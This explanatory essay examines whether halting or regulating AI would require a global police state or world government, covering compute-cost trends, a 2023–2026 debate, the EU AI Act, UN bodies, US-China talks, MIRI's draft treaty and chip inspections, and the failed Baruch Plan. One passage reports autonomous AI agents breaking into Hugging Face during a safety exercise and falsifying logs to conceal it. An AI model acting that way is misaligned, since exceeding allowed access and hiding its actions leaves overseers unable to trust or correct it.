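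The formula also assumes constant rates and covers only the final training run, leaving out salaries and failed experiments. It gives the cost of a dangerous model only if today's largest models are already dangerous enough to ban. Even if a dangerous model needed 100 times as much computation, and so initially cost $10 billion, the cost would fall to $100 million in less than four years at a rate of 2.5.

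### Would a halt slow the fall in cost?

The rates in the formula come from a period when companies could spend as much as they liked on AI, which would change under a halt. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts reply to Matthew Barnett and others, Jeffrey Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people move to other industries.

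If he is right, the bottom rows of the table are more realistic than the top ones. If a is 1.5 instead of 3, the time until a training run costs $1,000 roughly doubles, from 8 years to 17. With no algorithmic progress, it takes about four decades.

Matthew Barnett would answer that small experiments are enough. The two writers could both be right, but about different people. A halt would remove most of the pay and the large experiments, and with them most of the professional researchers. Hobbyists and academics might continue to publish ideas, but without large training runs they would find it harder to learn which ideas work at scale. One of the most important facts in the dispute is therefore how much past progress depended on large experiments, and neither writer measures it.

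A halt on AI training would do less to slow hardware, since people also buy faster chips for games, phones and scientific research. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of that year's debate, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that once people can train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, governments must ban all computing, restrict it more and more severely (to 1990 MS-DOS machines, then to punch cards), or accept that someone will build the AI. Using an online forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI for 2040, he found that even drastic limits on computing power delayed the date only to 2070.

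### Whether governments would build the police force

Even if a permanent halt required a global police state, a halt wouldn't necessarily produce one, because governments might let the halt fail.

Alexander thinks it is "silly to worry about world dictatorships" here. He says treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to change their minds when it affects their laptops and gaming computers, and especially if their country has to give up sovereignty. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay similarly said that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule.

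Matthew Barnett replied that totalitarian government isn't a remote possibility. About 26% of the world's population already lives in what political scientists call closed autocracies, and most governments have grown over the past two centuries. This is good evidence that a single country can become a police state, but weaker evidence for a global one, which would need China and the United States to submit to the same authority.

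Nora Belrose, another participant in the debate, objected to a pause because she thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny, Alexander reports. If the pause failed, she expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power in countries that hadn't joined, and relations between members and non-members to become hostile. If it succeeded, she wrote in a passage Heninger quotes, the government needed to enforce it would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny".

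The two halves of her objection are compatible because they describe different outcomes, but they can't both be large risks of the same policy. If a global pause is very unlikely to succeed, the chance that a successful pause leads to tyranny is also small, and the main harm would come from the failed attempt. Matthew Barnett recognises this when he says the need for global coordination can be treated either as a reason to doubt that an indefinite pause is feasible or as one of its harms.

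Alexander reports that David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the debate, answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. An imperfect treaty would be useful if the aim were to delay dangerous systems by several years, because each large project it stopped would add to the delay, though it would be useless against a danger that a single violator could cause.

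Alexander, otherwise sceptical, thinks every government might overreact and move towards a police state if an AI did something extreme, such as launching nuclear weapons. Bostrom similarly thinks that if his imaginary cheap bombs destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

This makes it harder to say whether regulation makes a global police power more or less likely. If governments are most likely to create one after a disaster, then a rule that prevents the disaster also makes the police power less likely. Bostrom similarly writes that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse project begun in a crisis. Such a project could also increase the risk, since a frightened government could later misuse the system. Bostrom calls a surveillance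 system that governments build but keep in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism".

### Centralised power without a world state

A halt could concentrate power without any world government. Quintin Pope, who also took part in the debate, thought that concentration of power was the main danger of AI in general. According to Alexander's summary, Pope reasoned that a dictator or a large company depends on human staff, who may refuse orders, while AI systems may be more loyal. He also argued that anyone with money or political power can turn it into more intelligence by running more AI systems. Pope therefore opposed rules that would reserve advanced AI for a few large companies on the ground that those companies were safer. He would support rules that helped small laboratories catch up or that limited the use of AI to centralise power.

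His objection applies to some halts more than others. If a treaty stopped everyone equally, no company would gain an advantage in new models, though the owners of the best existing ones might. Many proposals, however, would let selected laboratories continue safety research, some of which needs advanced models, so only those laboratories would have the most capable systems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also raises the concern that international limits on AI capabilities tend to concentrate power, especially if they allow safety research to progress. It still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI development.

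People who worry about world government could therefore want different changes to the same treaty than people who share Pope's concern. The first group would leave enforcement to national governments, but that would not address Pope's concern if each government then licensed a single company.

### A pause of years and a pause of decades

Matthew Barnett's argument applies to a halt that lasts until training is cheap. Many proposals in the 2023 debate were for much shorter pauses. In Alexander's summary, one group wanted to pause for a limited time just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the best models to study. Manheim wanted to pause only until governments had set up an agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, that would test the most advanced models and let smaller ones through quickly. Governments would restrict chip exports only to countries that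 didn't cooperate.

During a pause of a few years, large training runs would probably still need large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors could concentrate on those. The enforcement methods in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mainly involve limiting access to large quantities of advanced chips and monitoring their use. The paper also mentions audits, mandatory reports and espionage, all of which states already use in other fields. At the table's slower rate of 1.5, someone would still need hundreds of chips after five years. At the rate of 6, one chip would be enough, and even a five-year pause would run into Matthew Barnett's problem.

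A short pause might also become a long one. Matthew Barnett thinks this would happen by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe. If a law required such proof before the pause could end, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades. He adds that hardware would keep improving during the pause, so ending it might cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The longer governments waited, the larger the jump would be, and the more nervous they would become about ending the pause.

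In the remarks that Alexander quotes, Manheim was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, which he had previously thought too optimistic. But he didn't believe that a policy would remain in place indefinitely after everyone agreed that it was irrelevant. The disagreement depends on how the law describes the end of the pause. Legislators would have to vote again to extend a pause with a fixed end date, but a pause that lasts until proof is provided could continue without any vote.

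Heninger doubts that even a long halt would need a police state. He points out that regulation almost stopped nuclear power plant construction in the United States for 45 years, yet the country remained a democracy and other industries kept growing. He also thinks it is easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it. Innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investment and the rule of law, and a country that ignores international rules rarely has all of these. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and the United States has often prosecuted people for what they did abroad.

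Most of the technologies he cites as precedents stayed expensive or difficult, which weakens the comparison. Nuclear plants did not become a thousand times cheaper every five years, so their history can't show what governments would have done if they had. His argument about invention avoids this problem, but only if the halt starts before anyone has built a dangerous system. Once someone has built one and the method is known, the task becomes preventing copies, which he agrees is harder.

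Heninger limits the claim. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He considers it useful for thinking about a 100-year pause, but he has much less to say about a 1,000-year one. He reports that Matthew Barnett agreed that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause and thought that only a much longer one would need something more dramatic. That position is more lenient than the "few decades" of the original essay, and it puts the two writers closer together than the titles of their pieces suggest.

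Heninger argues that force isn't enough for the very long term. Any institution that lasts for centuries must persuade each new generation to maintain it, and he sees no reason a police state would do this better than ordinary law. Persuasion may work well on most people, but it can't solve what Bostrom calls the type 1 problem, in which a few unpersuaded people can cause the disaster. A ban can also be terrible without a police state. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* objected on the website LessWrong that 50 years is long enough for most of the people he loves to die of old age, and that this might itself be a dystopia.

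### The closing window

If control becomes harder every year, governments that may want to halt AI later have a reason to prepare now. Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett) makes this case. He works on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), he and Aaron Scher wrote that the present course of AI development is highly likely to end in catastrophe.

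In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Smuggling and legal sales could spread so many chips around the world that nobody could be sure of having found them all. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. A company could also release a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could order everyone to delete it, but they couldn't verify that every copy was gone, and a ban on training new models would come too late.

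*The Closing Window* doesn't give a date for any of this. Peter Barnett writes that there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's capabilities until its developer has trained it. He therefore advises governments to act early, with measures he expects to cost relatively little today. An article in Just Security cites the view of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that chip controls only buy time because technology eventually spreads past them.

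Matthew Barnett and Peter Barnett agree that cheaper computing and better algorithms make AI harder to control. Matthew concludes that people shouldn't seek an indefinite pause, because maintaining one would probably require a police state. Peter concludes that governments should act while lighter controls can still work. These positions are compatible if the controls are meant to make a short halt possible, because a government could track large stocks of chips for years without planning a permanent ban.

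They conflict if the danger lasts for decades. An early start may keep enforcement limited to data centres for longer, but not permanently if people eventually learn to train dangerous models on home computers. Governments would then face the choice that Matthew Barnett describes unless they had a defence that works even when such models exist. Peter Barnett's measures would give them more time to find one.

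## How much power do AI laws and treaty proposals move above the state?

The AI laws in force in late 2026 move almost no power above the state. The exception is the European Union's AI Act, which relies on powers that member countries gave the Union long before the Act. Some proposals would go much further. Under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), most countries would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train even a medium-sized model.

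The table places the main arrangements on the steps from national law to world government.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? | Can a state leave? | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National and US state laws | Yes, on companies | The government that made them | It can repeal them | National law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | Nobody | It can stay away | Below a treaty |
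| US-China AI dialogue | No | Nobody | Either side can stop talking | Below a treaty |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, on states that ratify it | Each state at home | Yes, on about three months' notice | Treaty |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on companies and member states | The European Commission and national authorities | Only by leaving the Union | Supranational body |
| Proposed: certification of jurisdictions | Yes, on states that join | Members, through their trade rules | Yes, at the cost of trade | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
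| Proposed: an agency like the IAEA | Yes, on states that join | The agency inspects and states respond | Yes | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
| Proposed: MIRI's draft, for the United States and China | Yes | Each checks the other | Yes, though nobody could easily enforce the conditions | Treaty with an inspecting agency |
| Proposed: MIRI's draft, for other countries | Yes, and members could use force against countries that never joined | Foreign inspectors, national authorities and, as a last resort, other members' armed forces | Only after giving up its AI chips | Between a supranational body and a world government, on one subject |

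### National laws and the EU AI Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Since 2023, China has required companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before publicly releasing chatbots that could influence opinion.

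Both laws count as serious here because they bind developers and carry penalties, but neither gives an international body any say. China is the stronger example, because its government has regulated AI heavily for three years and guards its sovereignty as closely as ever. In the United States, Congress could override state AI laws with a federal one (preemption), which would move power from states such as California to the federal government, but not to any international body.

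The EU AI Act binds states from above. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk and, in the last resort, have the model withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and places stricter duties on its provider. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses.

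A member government can't repeal the EU's AI Act alone. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, argued against binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023 and now has to accept them. But the EU could already make law for its members' common market, and the AI Act is one of hundreds of uses of that power. The Act therefore isn't proof that AI regulation creates supranational government.

The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so the Commission will often deal with American and Chinese firms. It has no police to send abroad, so its leverage is that a company that refuses to comply can lose access to about 450 million consumers.

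### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it that September. The convention requires states to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's terms or take other suitable measures. States can exempt activities that protect their national security.

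The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Those states report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which can't fine anyone or strike down a law.

The United Nations has even less power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue, at which governments discuss AI with companies and other groups. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and lost, but the result placed no obligations on it.

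Both ideas came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body. The body called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ so much. At the time, 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives outside the UN. The advisory body also considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small office inside the UN Secretariat instead.

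The members left open the option of creating an agency later, writing that states might need to consider one with enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested several possible triggers, including the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge.

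Someone who expects regulation to lead step by step to world government could fairly cite this passage, because in it an official body describes the next step and what might prompt it. But states would have to choose to take that step, and in 2026 they had some reason to. That summer, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on a hotline when they met in September.

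### The US-China dialogue

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI. At the September summit in Washington, the two countries also agreed on a channel for messages about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share.

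The United States and China have not fully agreed on what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of this creates a legal duty. Experts who spoke to VOA expected the countries to notify each other of incidents but not to govern AI together. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the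 relationship allowed.

Another, the consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. So national regulation can make international cooperation easier, which slightly supports the causal version of the world-government claim, although the cooperation here would consist of phone calls between two governments.

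When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A day later, Bessent said the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

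### How rules spread without a world authority

Countries can end up with similar rules even if no authority above them sets any. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one way this happens the Brussels effect. A company that sells in Europe must follow European rules there, and if making a separate version of its product for other markets costs too much, it follows them everywhere. For example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide in 2018. Other governments also copy European laws, partly because their exporters already comply.

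The effect should be strongest for rules about how a company trains a frontier model, because few companies would pay to train it twice. Rules about what a finished product may do are easier to confine to Europe. In 2024, for example, Apple withheld its new AI features from European iPhones, citing EU competition law.

The Brussels effect reduces national control a little, since Congress has no vote on EU rules that may shape how Californian companies work. But those companies can leave the European market, and the US government can retaliate. The EU also can't stop an American in Ohio from using a product that breaks European law.

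Another way is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's approval, so that a company needs only one. American and European regulators accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. A plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because the United States and Switzerland both follow standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The same could work for AI if the European Commission accepted an American auditor's findings. Each government would keep its own law and could stop recognising the other's approvals.

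Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects competition between governments to limit how far their rules converge. Companies can move to countries with more lenient rules, but they face a costly patchwork if every country insists on its own strict ones. He thinks this will push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, while the high stakes push others towards isolation. He reasons from the history of privacy, competition and intellectual property law, so this is a prediction about AI rather than a finding. If he is right, there will probably be several blocs with different rules.

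### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is useful for testing the world-government claim because it is so specific. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want the halt to cover every country because they expect a narrower one to fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

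The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the draft's limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data for review and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

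The limits on chips support the limits on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. Such a group cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. The country would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but need approval to move them and supervision to destroy them.

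The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken the computing limit every year. Countries would have to control or prohibit work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach anything in the prohibited category.

An Executive Council would govern all this, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who could only make recommendations. In this respect the draft takes more power from an ordinary member than the EU does, since EU governments get to vote even if they are outvoted.

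The United States and China would give up much less. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole Council, so either country could block one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft has each country gather its own intelligence on the other. Neither would be under a higher authority, as it would be under a world government.

### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips from its size and electricity use, and can probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find smaller sites, governments would need sales records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

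Someone could break the limit without a large site. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, 100 would take about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. But the resulting model would be roughly as large as those already in wide use in 2025. A hidden project to build superintelligence would probably need far more chips, unless algorithms improved greatly.

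New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new chip and track it to a declared data centre. But China's chip industry is growing, and each new supply chain would need its own inspectors.

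Once the chips were in a known place, inspectors would need to check what the chips were being used for. Training requires chips to exchange data very quickly, while running a finished model, called inference, requires much less communication, so slow cables between the chips could allow inference but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched.

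Several parts of this are not ready. Inspectors could check chips remotely if the chips could securely report their own use, but current chips probably have flaws that an owner could exploit. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until such chips are available, inspectors would have to stay on site or existing chips would have to be turned off.

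Inspectors would also find it much harder to tell what a finished model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much by doing research. That assumption would make inspectors' work easier, but it has become less safe as models have improved.

Better chips could strengthen the authority. One option in the draft would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it can't verify what they are doing. Countries would host fewer foreign inspectors, but an international body could enforce its decisions without help from any national police force, a power the IAEA has never had.

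### Milder designs

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each country's AI rules and enforcement met a common standard. It would certify countries rather than companies, so it would never need to deal with developers directly. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

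The United Nations advisory body described working examples of this approach. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Governments review each other's performance, and a poor review damages a country's reputation. Countries enforce common aviation safety standards by restricting access to their markets.

An agency like the IAEA would go further, since its own inspectors would enter data centres. It could, for example, confirm that every training run above 10^26 operations had the audits its country had promised to require. It would report violations and leave the response to states. The advisory body doubted the comparison with nuclear power, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. The comparison works better for training frontier models, at least while that takes thousands of chips,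 but poorly for what people do with a model afterwards.

Both designs would suit audits and incident reports, but neither could stop every country from building a dangerous system. MIRI proposes harsher terms because it wants a ban, which a single violator could defeat.

### Who would be forced, and by whom

Under certification, the pressure on a country that refused to join would be economic. It could be severe, but countries can already apply such pressure without a treaty. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. None of the five countries had a vote on the rule, which was meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad.

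MIRI's draft would start with similar pressure, cutting off chips and the machines that make them, and then add sanctions. If there were credible evidence that a country was still trying to build superintelligence, or about to start, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They would have to be proportionate and a last resort, could not aim at conquest or a change of government, and would have to stop once the danger had passed. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

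Countries that never joined would be exposed to all of this. A treaty normally binds only those that accept it, so Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model comes close to one. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still be open to attack if it resumed the banned work.

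For a country like Brazil, this would in many ways resemble a world government that dealt only with AI. Two foreign powers could change the rules without Brazil's vote, leaving would not restore its freedom to build advanced AI, and other countries could use military force to uphold the rules. The main differences are that the force would come from national armies whose governments chose to act, and that nobody could safely use it against the two most powerful members. The result would be joint American and Chinese control over one technology. People who dislike world government may not find that much better, but the danger is domination by two states, which could also quarrel with each other.

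The designs differ even more in how they would treat individuals. Certification or an inspecting agency would leave people subject only to their own country's laws. Under MIRI's draft, each country would set up or empower an agency to watch AI research and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the treaty's staff could track where people who used to do restricted work are employed. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That could let an international court try a scientist directly.

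Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. To anyone who doubts either point, the surveillance is a definite harm meant to prevent a speculative one. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

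The extent of the surveillance would depend on how many people could do the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A determined government could track that many people without monitoring everyone else. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If better methods ever let a small team build a dangerous system with ordinary computers, governments would have reason to watch many of them too.

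## What happened when other dangerous technologies were said to require world government?

After 1945, many scientists and philosophers thought humanity had to choose between world government and nuclear war. States made treaties instead of forming a world government, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though the treaties didn't stop the great powers from building tens of thousands of warheads. Governments have also restrained chemical weapons, biological weapons and human cloning without a world government, with mixed success.

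### One world or none

In 1946 a group of atomic scientists published a book of essays called *One World or None*. Albert Einstein, one of the contributors, had already argued that war was inevitable as long as sovereign nations had great power, and that the United States should give the secret of the bomb to a world government, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. In the version of his argument preserved by Papers Past, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found this government and hand over all their military strength to it. He admitted he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

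By 1947 Einstein thought world government was "certain to come in time". In a passage that The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints, he added that no member should be allowed to secede, and accepted that this created a risk of civil war. PeaceVoice's *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* reports that Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann joined his call for a "Federal Constitution of the World".

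The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a more precise reason why treaties wouldn't be enough. In a speech reported by The Spectator (1947), he called resolutions against the bomb futile. He thought that international inspection might stop countries from making it in peacetime, but that once a war began, only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could stop them from making it again.

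Russell also called on the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). One audience member remembered him arguing for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. Several American generals also favoured a preventive war.

Thiel could fairly cite this episode, since fear of a weapon led even a famous pacifist to consider imposing peace by force. But the American government didn't try it. Zaidi and Dafoe say this was partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the military was weak, as the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where to aim them.

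### An international owner for the atom

The American government proposed a powerful world authority for atomic energy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The committee's expert advisers, led by Oppenheimer, first looked for a workable inspection system but gave up. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contains their reasons.

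The main problem with controlling atomic energy was that peaceful and military work overlap. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, so a country with a civilian programme has already done part of the work towards a bomb. If every country ran its own plants, each would suspect the others, and a ban that relied on good faith and inspectors would encourage secret evasion. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a ban on all atomic energy would require "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" and still provide no security.

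The advisers wanted to end the rivalry by giving all the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, run its own reactors and do its own research on explosives. Countries could run power plants on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in bombs, though the treatment turned out not to work.

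Sole ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. An inspector visiting a national uranium mine would have to work out what the uranium was for, whereas any mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country could seize them all.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch changed it to leave more mining and refining to licensed private companies. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including Nuremberg-style trials of individuals. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*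 (1946), proposed making national atomic agencies subordinate to the Authority wherever the Authority's work required this.

This would have been a supranational body on one subject, with stronger powers than the European Union has today. Baruch told the delegates that if they could control atomic weapons, they might also control other weapons of mass destruction and eventually eliminate war, because a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. People who fear that AI rules will grow into a world government expect the same kind of progression, which Baruch openly wanted in 1946 as an official negotiator for the most powerful country in the world.

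### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with another plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would keep its bombs until international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first.

Baruch made the Security Council veto the central issue, and some delegates privately called his position "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement, the real sanction would be war, which other countries could wage without the Council's approval. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made this point at the time. His argument also applies to AI treaties, because formally removing a veto doesn't give anyone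 the power to punish the United States or China.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could back out. Wallace compared this to asking a card player to show his only two cards before the other side decided whether to continue the game. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack, and they had some reason to, since some American generals wanted one.

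Zaidi and Dafoe describe the resulting problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would make the other side vulnerable. A map of Soviet atomic sites, for example, would have had real military value. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI treaties, nevertheless treats the power countries would give up as largely symbolic. It concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be good for humanity.

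Neither government much wanted an agreement anyway. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials saw little urgency because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. Two of the government's senior scientists estimated three or four, according to a 1972 study for Congress, available on GovInfo. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

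The UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the Security Council in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that better policymaking probably wouldn't have saved the talks. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a much less hostile relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union.

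They also find it remarkable that a plan this radical got so far. That supports the part of the world-government claim that says a frightening enough technology can make governments consider schemes they would normally dismiss. The same history is evidence against the rest of the claim, because the two governments that mattered most refused to obey a common authority even though fear of the bomb was strong and fresh.

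### What governments did instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is far weaker than Baruch's Authority would have been, since it doesn't own the world's mines or reactors. When it finds a violation, its board can refer the case to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect a test from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Fallout declined, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China didn't sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

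Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian programmes, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined, and any of them can leave on three months' notice. The agency's inspectors make roughly 3,000 visits a year to count nuclear material, take samples, and check seals and cameras.

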